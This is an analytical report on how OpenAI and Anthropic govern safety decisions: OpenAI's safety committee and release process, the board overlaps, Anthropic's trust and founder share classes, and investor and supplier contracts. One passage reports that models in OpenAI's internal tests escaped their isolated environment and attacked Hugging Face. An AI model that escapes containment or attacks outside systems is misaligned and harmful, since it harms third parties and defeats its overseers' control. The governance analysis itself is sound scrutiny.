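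The committee oversees both the development and release of models, but the only order the memorandum spells out is a halt to release. That power is of little use against a danger that arises months before release, unless somebody tells the committee about it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in internal tests had escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests and advised that there was no need to stop them. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee knew about the earlier escapes. OpenAI has since assigned the committee to oversee the investigation.

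The committee could have its own staff for this. OpenAI Group must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. This right would address Aghion and Tirole's worry about overseers who rely on managers for information. But Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff overseeing the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in 2026 that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the public benefit corporation "ensures safety".

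### A model's path to release

Press accounts disagree about who has the final say over releases. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* reports that the committee has final authority. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, writes that Altman or someone he designates makes the ultimate decision. The rules that applied to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, show errors in both accounts.

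Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff first run automated tests for capabilities that could cause severe harm and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The group judges whether the model has reached a threshold and can ask for deeper investigation. A model at the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical threshold also needs them during development. OpenAI's model Astra reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that, with the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

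A further report then describes the safeguards, and the advisory group recommends releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening its protections. OpenAI's leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or a designate, appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms. Leadership makes every final decision under the framework, including whether to accept any remaining risk, and can decide without the group, which has no ability to "filibuster". The decision to release Astra therefore belonged to Altman or someone he had chosen. Changes to the framework follow the same process, so the person who applies the thresholds also has the last word within management on where to set them.

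Under the framework OpenAI wrote in April 2025, before the recapitalisation, the Safety and Security Committee comes after the chief executive. It can review decisions and demand information, but the board holds the power to reverse them. The later agreement with California goes further, confirming that the committee itself can order a halt. OpenAI can rewrite the framework whenever it likes, but the agreement ends only if both parties consent in writing.

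The chief executive decides whether to release a model, and the committee can overrule the chief executive. Neither document allows the reverse. If the committee does nothing, the chief executive's decision stands, unless the unpublished contract requires approval in advance. In practice, the arrangement seems to fall between release unless the committee objects and release only with its approval. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested two delays and had caused others by asking for data before its "final review".

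These rules may soon change, as OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Stokel-Walker described the same chain of approval in November. OpenAI published a separate document in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements, but it does not replace the Preparedness Framework, which "remains the foundation" of the company's approach (OpenAI, 2026).

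### Two boards with nearly the same members

At the start of September 2026, the Foundation had ten directors. Nine of them, including Altman, also sat on OpenAI Group's board, so they supervise themselves when the Foundation's board supervises the company's directors. They must take annual training on the duties they owe to each board.

Many of the directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Not For Private Gain counts six of the ten as having commercial links to the company or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and the two newest directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run banks that are OpenAI customers. The agreement with California requires most of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent, but it lets that company's board decide who qualifies. Under a narrow definition, only Altman, the one manager among them, would fail to qualify.

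In November 2025, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on OpenAI Group's board. The committee's chair must be a director of the Foundation and may not be a director of OpenAI Group, so he is not accountable as a director for the company's results. He can attend all of OpenAI Group's board and committee meetings, and he receives the information its directors regularly get, plus anything they receive on safety. But the other three of the committee's four members at that time must have sat on both boards. The Foundation's board can also change the committee's powers if it gives California advance notice.

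The agreement gave the Foundation until late October 2026 to have a second director who served only on its own board. On 9 September it appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee. The Foundation made him a non-voting observer on OpenAI Group's board, as the agreement called for, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors now serve on both.

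The Foundation said it wanted people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions" and cited his technical judgment and his experience testing advanced models for the US government. He remains in government as a senior adviser but will recuse himself from all model evaluations and anything involving OpenAI.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of human control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, though he describes these figures as subjective and unstable. He says the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thinks OpenAI could reduce it substantially, including by slowing development where necessary. A director with these estimates will see more value in a halt than one who considers disaster unlikely, and Christiano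 has the expertise to question test results. He still has only one vote on the committee and one of eleven on the board. He also asked the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but nobody can apply that standard to the committee while its contract stays private.

### What the states can enforce

The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change in OpenAI Group's mission, a material reduction in the rights of the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The California Attorney General can hire experts to review the most important transactions and charge the Foundation for their work. Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's staff every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI Group must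 publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Delaware receives advance notice of significant changes in governance.

Notice gives an attorney general three weeks to object, negotiate or go to court, but no veto. OpenAI has accepted that the Superior Court in San Francisco will settle disputes under the agreement. If the Foundation abolished the committee without warning, or OpenAI Group shut Kolter out of a meeting, California would have a clear breach to sue over. It would have a much weaker case if the committee looked at a dangerous model and let it through, because the agreement requires that the committee exist and have certain powers, but includes little about when it must use them. Neither state reserved the power to stop a release itself.

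California also has an economic stake in OpenAI. The agreement begins with praise for the company's contribution to the state, which it puts at thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in economic benefit, and its first numbered promise is to keep both headquarters there. An attorney general who pressed the company hard on safety would have to consider whether it might leave. This resembles the hold-up problem in a milder form, with the government as the dependent partner.

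### Whether the Foundation would use its powers

Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, thinks the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. She also told Stokel-Walker that outsiders can hardly judge how well OpenAI governs itself, because it has to publish so little. Directors who sit on both boards, she said, will find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

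Aprill and Fried agree that the legal powers are real, and both give reasons to expect restraint in using them. Fried told Gioino that OpenAI's directors are no more constrained than their predecessors were in 2023. He objects that guardians whom investors can't remove have too much power, and he accepts that the Foundation can veto decisions on safety. But he doubts that the present directors will do anything drastic soon.

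The evidence that Altman controls the directors is weaker. The Foundation's board fills its own seats and Altman has one vote, so Gioino's account of Fried's argument overstates his formal role in saying that he selected the current board himself. Adam D'Angelo, who voted to dismiss him in 2023, still sits on both boards. Altman may still have influence over the directors, since most of them joined after he outlasted the board that dismissed him, and they know that their predecessors lost their seats.

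Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen went further than either of them in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), calling the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The two delays Kolter described in his testimony are now some evidence that it has, and he added that the committee had met no resistance. This evidence is not strong, because even a weak board should be able to obtain a short delay. A refusal to release a profitable model would be a much better test of the committee's authority.

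A stock market listing may test the structure sooner. OpenAI's chief financial officer told employees in August 2026 that it would go public in 2027 or earlier. Fried expects OpenAI to ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement if the Foundation's powers depress the share price, though the attorneys general could refuse. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the committee's contract would both survive a listing. Any proposal to let new investors vote for directors would go first to the Foundation's board. Nine of the eleven people deciding there would also be directors of the company raising the money.

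## What Anthropic's governing documents provide

At OpenAI, one nonprofit appoints every director of the commercial company. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, and since the company listed in November 2026, its seven co-founders have controlled the election of the other three. The co-founders also manage Anthropic, so the trust's value as a check depends on what it can do when the founders disagree with it.

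### The trust's design in 2023

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, explains the structure the three helped draft as Anthropic's outside lawyers. By their account, the founders thought AI might soon become immensely powerful, while its developers did not yet face the laws and norms that restrain makers of other powerful technologies. The founders also believed that Anthropic could lead on safety only if commercially successful. They wanted to commit the company to its mission and still let investors make money.

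Anthropic's trust is a "purpose trust", a form that Delaware allows. Its trustees must pursue a stated aim, whereas most trusts exist for particular beneficiaries. The aim closely follows the balancing duty of a public benefit corporation's directors and gives the trustees similar latitude. Unlike OpenAI Group's directors, Anthropic's trustees are not required to disregard stockholders' interests on safety and security issues.

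The company chose the first trustees. Since then, the serving trustees choose new ones for one-year terms, and must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Trustees can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to their purpose. The company can refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the right to request information makes it easier for the trustees to become informed, but they still have to know what to ask for.

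The trust agreement lets both Anthropic and groups of stockholders who have owned a large enough stake for long enough sue the trustees to enforce the trust. This gives the right of enforcement to the company the trustees oversee and the investors they are supposed to resist. Morley and colleagues mention no similar right for a public official, although two attorneys general bargained with OpenAI on the public's behalf.

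The trust's formal authority was to grow as time passed or Anthropic reached fundraising milestones. It would have the right to elect one of five directors at first, then two, and then three.

### Who the trustees are and whom they appointed

The trust was slow to use this right. In April 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Its appointees then held four of the seven seats for the first time, about two and a half years after the trust's creation. The other three were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Jay Kreps, a software executive.

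The trust's appointees held a majority of board seats for a matter of weeks. Kreps resigned in May, and *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the trust had still not replaced him on 7 October. The board then had three trust appointees and three other directors. Common stockholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Preferred stockholders had elected Yasmin Razavi. The charter let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. If the board had split according to who elected each director, Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote, although the trust was entitled to a majority throughout.

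Kreps may have left because of a conflict of interest, as loops supposes, and finding a good replacement can take months. The delay still matters because each empty seat leaves the trust with one fewer vote, and it had only one more than it needed.

The trust has also had trouble keeping its five seats full. Four were filled in late October, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security, joined in October.

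Morley and colleagues described the original trustees as experts in AI and ethics. They included Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who is now a director of the OpenAI Foundation. Anthropic still lists AI safety first among the fields trustees are meant to know well, but none of the present four became known for work in it. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

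The change is defensible, since trustees choose directors and do not test models. Bernanke has relevant experience from running an institution that has to resist pressure from politicians and markets. But the trust's directors have the same gap. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists Narasimhan and Liddell as the members of the board's safety and risk committee. A drug company has to show that its products are safe before selling them, so Narasimhan knows that kind of decision well. He would still depend on Anthropic's staff to explain whether a test for deception by a model was any good, while Kolter and Christiano, on OpenAI's committee, could judge that for themselves.

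### Five classes of shares

In September 2026, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a special class of shares for its founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The registration statement Anthropic filed on 26 October divides its common stock into five classes. In the table, "general votes" are votes on matters put to stockholders generally, including the election of directors the trust does not choose.

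| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other stockholders | One per share, but together no more than 49.9% of general votes while Class F exists | Yes | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None | A holder who joins a competitor loses it |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | None | Ends after fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days |
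| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A | Generally converts to Class A on sale to an unaffiliated buyer |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four directors, with no general vote | None | None |

The founders hold the Class F share through a limited liability company, the Founder LLC. Selling more Class A stock does not reduce its 50.1%. Entrepreneurs usually give up some control with each round of funding, but neither the listing nor a private sale of another $26 billion in shares, reported in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), weakened the founders' control.

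By Lichtenberg's figures, Anthropic's seven founders own about 10% of the company but control more than half of the general vote. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. Each founder could give away 98% of their Class A shares and keep the same say over Class F.

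### Counting the votes

Suppose the trust and the founders disagree about a board decision, such as whether to dismiss the chief executive. If every seat is filled and directors side with whoever elected them, the trust wins by four votes to three. After a dismissal, the founders could keep Dario Amodei on the board, because they control the election to his seat, but they could not make him chief executive again. The result is less certain in practice, because directors have a duty to use independent judgment and may disagree with the trustees. The trust can remove its own appointees, but finding replacements takes time, and one vacancy among them would tie the vote at three to three. If the tie-break in the earlier charter survived the listing, the chief executive would then decide, unless the vote was about him.

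The founders win any general vote if they vote together. Their Class F share gives them 50.1% of the vote, and their own Class A shares raise the total to at least 55%. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic warned buyers of Class A stock that their votes would not usually change any result. But under Delaware law, a merger or a change to the charter normally needs the approval of both the board and the stockholders, so the trust's directors and the founders can each block a sale of the company that the other wants.

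A majority of the founders directs the Class F share, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). If the founders split four to three, the four cast all 50.1% of the vote. The other three can vote their own Class A shares the other way but cannot change the result. The Amodei siblings therefore need only two other founders to control every general vote.

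If no majority can agree, the share's votes follow the proportions of the Class A vote. For example, if one founder abstains and the others split three to three, while Class A holders vote 60% in favour and 40% against, the Class F votes split the same way and the proposal passes. A deadlock among the founders therefore leaves the decision to the other stockholders, including investors who otherwise have little influence. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities under permanent proxies. These votes make no difference while the founders agree, but they could help him win in a deadlock.

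A founder leaves the Founder LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause". A founder who resigns in protest over safety therefore gives up a vote on the Class F share and leaves control to the colleagues who disagreed. As founders leave, fewer people can direct the 50.1%. If three remained, two of them, such as the Amodei siblings, would be enough.

The Class F share ends after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining. Ya Libnan adds that successors count towards this number, so founder control could outlast most of the founders. When it ends, Class A holders will elect three directors and the trust will still elect four, which would make the trust the strongest body in the company. KSL reports that the board will then split into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. Even if the trust's share also disappeared, a hostile investor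 would normally need to win two annual elections to gain a majority of the seven seats.

### Who can overrule the trust

In 2023, Morley and colleagues described three ways to make major changes to the trust. The trustees and stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. A supermajority of stockholders could also act without the trustees' consent. The lawyers called this power a "failsafe" for investors and wrote that the required supermajority would increase over time, but they gave no percentages.

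In June 2026, Fortune reported that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. In early October, loops found no such provision in the company's charter. The charter required the trust's consent to convert its shares into ordinary ones, so loops inferred that any override had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

Anthropic then filed the trust agreement and its agreements with the founders as exhibits to the registration statement. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if employees join them. This arrangement has applied since the listing and is why employees have their own voting class. According to Popular AI, the Class E vote covers specified protections in the company's structure.

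The distribution of votes also counts against the older accounts. Outside investors hold less than half of the general vote, so they cannot form a majority without the founders, let alone a supermajority. Amazon and Google, which might have been able to organise a supermajority, hold mainly non-voting shares. The founders, with about 55% of the general vote, would also fall well short of a large supermajority, such as two thirds, on their own.

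Fried and Reiter praised the override in May 2026 because it let investors remove guardians who went too far. Since November, the override's main holders have been the founders, whom the trust is supposed to oversee. Trustees who want to keep their powers now have less reason to fear investors and more reason to avoid conflict with management.

Employees are therefore an important check on the founders, but their independence is hard to judge. Many may have joined because of Anthropic's mission and would refuse to help weaken it. But the founders decide whom to hire and promote, and many employees own shares that would lose value in a long halt. An employee who moves to a rival loses the Class E vote, so some of the people with the most reason to object will no longer have a say. At OpenAI in 2023, nearly all the staff sided with the chief executive against the board.

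Some of the documents behind this structure remain private. The charter that loops examined referred to a voting agreement between the trust and other stockholders, which could have limited the trust's choice of directors. Rijo's list of the 33 exhibits includes a stockholders' agreement and an investors' rights agreement but nothing called a voting agreement. Such agreements usually end when a company lists, which may be why it is missing. Anthropic also blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts. The trust had no duty to file public reports, so outsiders can read its rules but can't learn how the trustees chose a director or what advice they gave.

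### Who decides on a release

Anthropic's prospectus contains no rule as clear as the one in OpenAI's agreement with California, which names a committee that can halt the release of a model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board on such decisions.

Anthropic's board has the power to stop a model's release. Delaware law puts a corporation's business under its directors' authority, so four votes would be enough, whether or not any company document mentions models. But nothing guarantees that managers will ask the board first, so a dangerous model could reach customers without a vote.

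Popular AI reports that the registration statement explicitly denies the trust's trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They can give advice and replace directors. To stop a launch due next week, they would have to learn of the danger and persuade their four directors to act. If that failed, they would have to find replacements willing to serve and wait for the new board to meet. The trust could replace directors in response to a long run of bad decisions, but seldom in time to stop a single one.

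It does have a right to advance notice of certain actions. According to loops, under the charter in force before the listing, these included transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. The right would not obviously cover an ordinary launch, which lets customers use a model but does not transfer it to another company.

Tangermann (2026) writes in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* that the trust can override the company on safety and delay or stop a release, which is true only if it refers to the slow route through the directors. Tangermann also quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, who points out that the trust has no authority over daily decisions and who does not expect it to be a key part of Anthropic's governance. The trust can change who runs the company by replacing four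 of its seven directors, so a former employee who doubted that it had "any meaningful power" went too far.

### For and against founder control

A halt fails if investors can replace the people who ordered it, but Anthropic's founders have largely removed this danger. Investors may sell their shares, but they cannot vote the founders out, and Anthropic has told them to expect some decisions that hurt its financial performance. In Aghion and Bolton's model, poor results transfer control to investors. The Class F share prevents stockholders from taking control by vote after poor results, although a supplier or lender could still use its contract to pressure the company.

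Founder control also helps protect Anthropic from a takeover. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, said in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that Elon Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that its directors would have breached their duties to stockholders by refusing it, even if they had thought him a poor owner for a public forum. A public benefit corporation's directors may weigh other interests. At Anthropic, a bidder who persuaded the directors would still need the founders' votes.

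There are also reasons to trust these founders more than most. They left OpenAI together in 2020 and have stayed together since. Seven people share power instead of one chief executive holding it, and some of them direct research, including Chris Olah, who leads the interpretability work. Olah has a formal vote on who sits on the board, while research leaders in other companies can advise or resign. The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which weakens the financial motive but doesn't remove it. At the listing's $1.5 trillion valuation, each founder's stake was worth about $21 billion, so each would keep more than $4 billion.

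Critics can still object that the structure also protects founders from everyone else, including investors, who sometimes want a company to be more careful. Shareholder activists tried for years to raise children's safety at the annual meetings of Meta, the owner of Facebook, and the company pushed back. Ya Libnan reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. Mark Zuckerberg could ignore those investors because he controlled Meta's votes. Anthropic's founders could likewise ignore a pension fund worried about a dangerous model.

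Among Anthropic's founders, Dario Amodei is chief executive, Daniela Amodei is both president and chair of the board, and Tom Brown is in charge of computing power. Because a single body, the trust, elects most of the board, Nasdaq's rules treat Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempt it from having an independent committee to nominate directors. KSL reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. The trust's power to choose directors has thus given a manager a larger role in overseeing management.

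A founder who keeps control after giving away most of her shares has less reason to avoid expensive mistakes, because she loses less when the company makes one. Investors don't seem to mind. The finance professor Jay Ritter found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Lichtenberg reports from Ritter's data that since 1980 such companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. These returns help explain why investors accept founder control, but they don't measure safety.

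Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, told The Verge that the trust and the founders together hold the power, so "you either trust" them to balance society's interests properly or you don't. This fairly describes the position of the public and outside investors, but it treats the trust and the founders as one group. The case for founder control is strong if the main threat to safety comes from investors, but much weaker if the founders come to believe that Anthropic must release a risky model to keep up with its rivals. The trust would then be the main formal check on them, and it would need four directors willing to vote against the chief executive and employees unwilling to help him overrule the trust.

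## What investors, suppliers and owners obtain by contract

Anthropic's founders can outvote every outside stockholder, but a company that needs other people's chips can come under pressure from someone with no vote. A financing agreement may release money only when revenue reaches a target, and a computing contract may require the company to pay for capacity it no longer wants. Microsoft has financed OpenAI since 2019 without appointing a voting director, and its contracts are an example of what an investor can obtain instead.

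### What Microsoft got for $13 billion

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI made Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, its exclusive cloud provider and chose Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling its technology. Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to the language model GPT-3 in 2020, and in January 2023 it committed a further $10 billion, according to Bloomberg. In November 2023, Semafor reported that OpenAI had received only a fraction of the $10 billion in cash and that much of the rest was computing on Azure, divided into instalments. OpenAI therefore depended on Microsoft for both funding and computing.

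The companies have since rewritten these terms several times.

| Date | Money | Cloud | Microsoft's rights to the technology | Role of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2023 | Microsoft commits $13 billion | Azure is the exclusive provider | Licence to OpenAI's models | OpenAI's board can declare AGI, which the licence does not cover |
| January 2025 | No new investment | Microsoft may match any offer of new capacity | Unchanged | Unchanged |
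| October 2025 | Microsoft holds about 27%; OpenAI agrees to buy another $250 billion of Azure services | Microsoft gives up first refusal | Models and products until 2032; research until 2030 or AGI | An expert panel must verify a declaration |
| April 2026 | OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030, up to a cap | Azure is the primary provider, but OpenAI may sell through any cloud | Licence until 2032, no longer exclusive | Payments no longer depend on it |

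According to Microsoft's announcement of the April 2026 terms, OpenAI's products still ship first on Azure, with an exception. But each revision made it harder for Microsoft to stop OpenAI's work by withholding computing power. OpenAI had also planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's chips, while Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action.

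OpenAI now depends less on one supplier but has promised far more money to suppliers as a group. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of OpenAI computing contracts at face value, including about $300 billion with the software company Oracle. Most of these contracts have no disclosed cancellation terms, so outsiders cannot tell how much OpenAI would still owe if it slowed down.

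### The clause on artificial general intelligence

When Microsoft first invested, OpenAI said it intended to license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies. By 2023, OpenAI stated on its website that the nonprofit's board would decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft's licence and other commercial terms would not cover AGI. On paper, the directors could therefore deny OpenAI's largest investor the most valuable technology the company might ever build.

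The AGI clause would have been hard to use, because OpenAI would have been cutting off Microsoft's expected income while still running its models on Microsoft's machines. The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had also agreed on a financial test for AGI, under which a system had to be capable of earning the maximum profits owed to early investors, about $100 billion. A system could be dangerous, or better than people at most work, long before it met that test.

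The October 2025 agreement took the final decision on AGI away from OpenAI's board by requiring an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration that it had been reached. According to Lockwood's notes on the agreement, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential development methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's rights to models and products now covered systems built after AGI, subject to "appropriate safety guardrails", but the announcement did not specify who would judge what was appropriate.

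In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI stated jointly that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed. Two months later they announced that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison (2026) compared the two statements and concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect. Directions on Microsoft interprets the new wording the same way.

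OpenAI's directors thus lost a source of leverage that they had never used. They also lost a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft lost one to deny it, which should make an honest judgment easier. The committee's power to halt a release is more useful for safety because it applies to any dangerous model, whether or not it is called AGI. It remains unclear whether Microsoft could use its licence to deploy a model that OpenAI's committee was holding back, although the companies have had a joint board to review releases.

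### Seven months in the boardroom

When Altman returned in November 2023, OpenAI gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat on the nonprofit's board. Bloomberg reported that Dee Templeton, a Microsoft vice-president, filled the seat. Microsoft could now expect to hear of another attempt to remove the chief executive before it happened.

Microsoft gave up its observer seat in July 2024, telling OpenAI that the new board had made enough progress that an observer was no longer necessary. Competition authorities in Europe, Britain and the United States were then examining the partnership, and the seat was an obvious thing to ask about. The Financial Times reported that Apple, which had been expected to send an observer, would not do so. OpenAI planned to hold regular meetings with its main partners and investors instead.

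Microsoft had no one in OpenAI's boardroom after that July, but it kept its exclusive cloud contract, its licence and its share of revenue. Its power over OpenAI's money and computing hardly changed, so the list of people in the boardroom was a poor guide to its influence.

### Money that depended on a restructuring

OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 at a valuation of $157 billion. According to documents that The New York Times reviewed, the investment would turn into debt if OpenAI did not become a for-profit business within two years. The investors would then have a right to repayment, which stockholders normally lack.

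In March 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank led OpenAI's next round, which was larger and had an earlier deadline for restructuring. The round was for up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, with $10 billion due first and the rest by the end of the year. SoftBank disclosed that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by 31 December 2025.

None of the reported conditions covered safety research or releases, but they made it expensive to keep the nonprofit's existing structure. The directors kept the formal authority to refuse a change throughout. If they had refused in 2025 because they concluded that the existing structure served the mission best, they would have given up $20 billion and faced having to repay another $6.6 billion.

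Investors did not get everything OpenAI had first proposed. In May 2025 OpenAI abandoned its plan to end the nonprofit's control, and SoftBank stayed in the funding round. The recapitalisation that October removed the cap on profits, about two months before SoftBank's deadline. SoftBank may have cared more about its returns than about who appointed the directors, or it may have expected those directors to cause little trouble. The deadline could even have helped the attorneys general win their 20 concessions, since OpenAI stood to lose $20 billion by missing it and so was badly placed to prolong the negotiation. That is a guess, but it illustrates how an investor's condition can also help other parties.

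### How suppliers finance Anthropic

Seven companies privately bought about $26.0 billion of Anthropic's non-voting stock when it listed. They were the chip and memory companies AMD, Broadcom, Micron and Nvidia, an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC, and the cloud companies Google and Microsoft. Zinner (2026) points out in *Anthropic After the IPO* that five of the seven already supplied Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Anthropic (2026) reported that the public and private sales together raised $119.5 billion before costs, after the banks running the sale used their option to buy extra shares.

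These buyers paid the same price as the public, $83 a share. What they lack in votes, some of them have in contracts.

Google's funding of Anthropic depends partly on Anthropic's sales. According to Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026), $30 billion of Google's April 2026 commitment depends on meeting performance targets. Under the terms in the October registration statement, Anthropic could request up to $20 billion until December 2030, according to Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026). Some conditions concern Anthropic's computing agreements with third parties, and others its revenue over the preceding 12 months. Google can defer the money tied to revenue targets.

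Amazon announced in April that it would invest $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and up to $20 billion later. The October filing describes a further $15 billion, which becomes available in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under its contracts with Amazon. A delay for safety reasons could postpone an instalment from Amazon if it slowed the use of new data centres, or one from Google if it held down sales, even if neither company expressed a view on safety. But Anthropic says it has historically exceeded Google's revenue targets, so only a long delay would be likely to postpone Google's instalment.

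The listing weakened this kind of pressure. Google bought about $10 billion of stock in the private sale, which halved the financing Anthropic could still request from it. AMD had promised up to $5 billion as Anthropic received and installed its chips, and it paid $2.5 billion of that at the listing. By Zinner's count, the two purchases turned $12.5 billion of conditional financing into cash that a future halt can't put at risk.

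Broadcom's financing is less flexible. Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes, which are promises to pay later, in place of rent. Rijo reports that Anthropic can't draw any of this sum in cash, so the credit can keep chips running during a difficult year but can't cover other expenses, such as researchers' salaries. The notes carry 9% interest, which is added to the debt instead of falling due each quarter. The rate is 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period".

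Anthropic also sells through its suppliers. Cloud marketplaces, where cloud companies' customers buy software, accounted for 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Before the listing, Amazon could choose to recover some of its older loans to Anthropic by deducting them from what it owed the company under their commercial agreements. An investor with commercial ties like these can get a meeting with the chief executive without holding a vote.

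The contracts limit Amazon's stake in Anthropic to 12% and Google's to 14.99%, but each investor may waive its own limit. Zinner, citing the final prospectus, reports that Amazon held 14.6% and Google 13.4% after the listing. Anthropic therefore gets little protection from the limits and more from the investors' lack of votes.

Anthropic's best protection against any one supplier is having several others. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Amazon for up to five gigawatts of capacity, with Google and Broadcom for another five, and with Elon Musk's SpaceX for access to its data centres. Amazon remained its main cloud provider and training partner. If one supplier withdrew, Anthropic could turn to the others, though perhaps not quickly or cheaply. The company told investors that computing bought on short notice costs significantly more than capacity under its long contracts.

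### How long Anthropic's money would last

Anthropic no longer seems to need to raise money every year, so it has less reason to worry about offending investors. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that it had $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments on 30 September 2026. The listing added about $117 billion after fees, for a total of roughly $249 billion. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts its operating loss for that quarter at $567 million. At that rate, the money it held before the listing would alone cover 58 years of losses.

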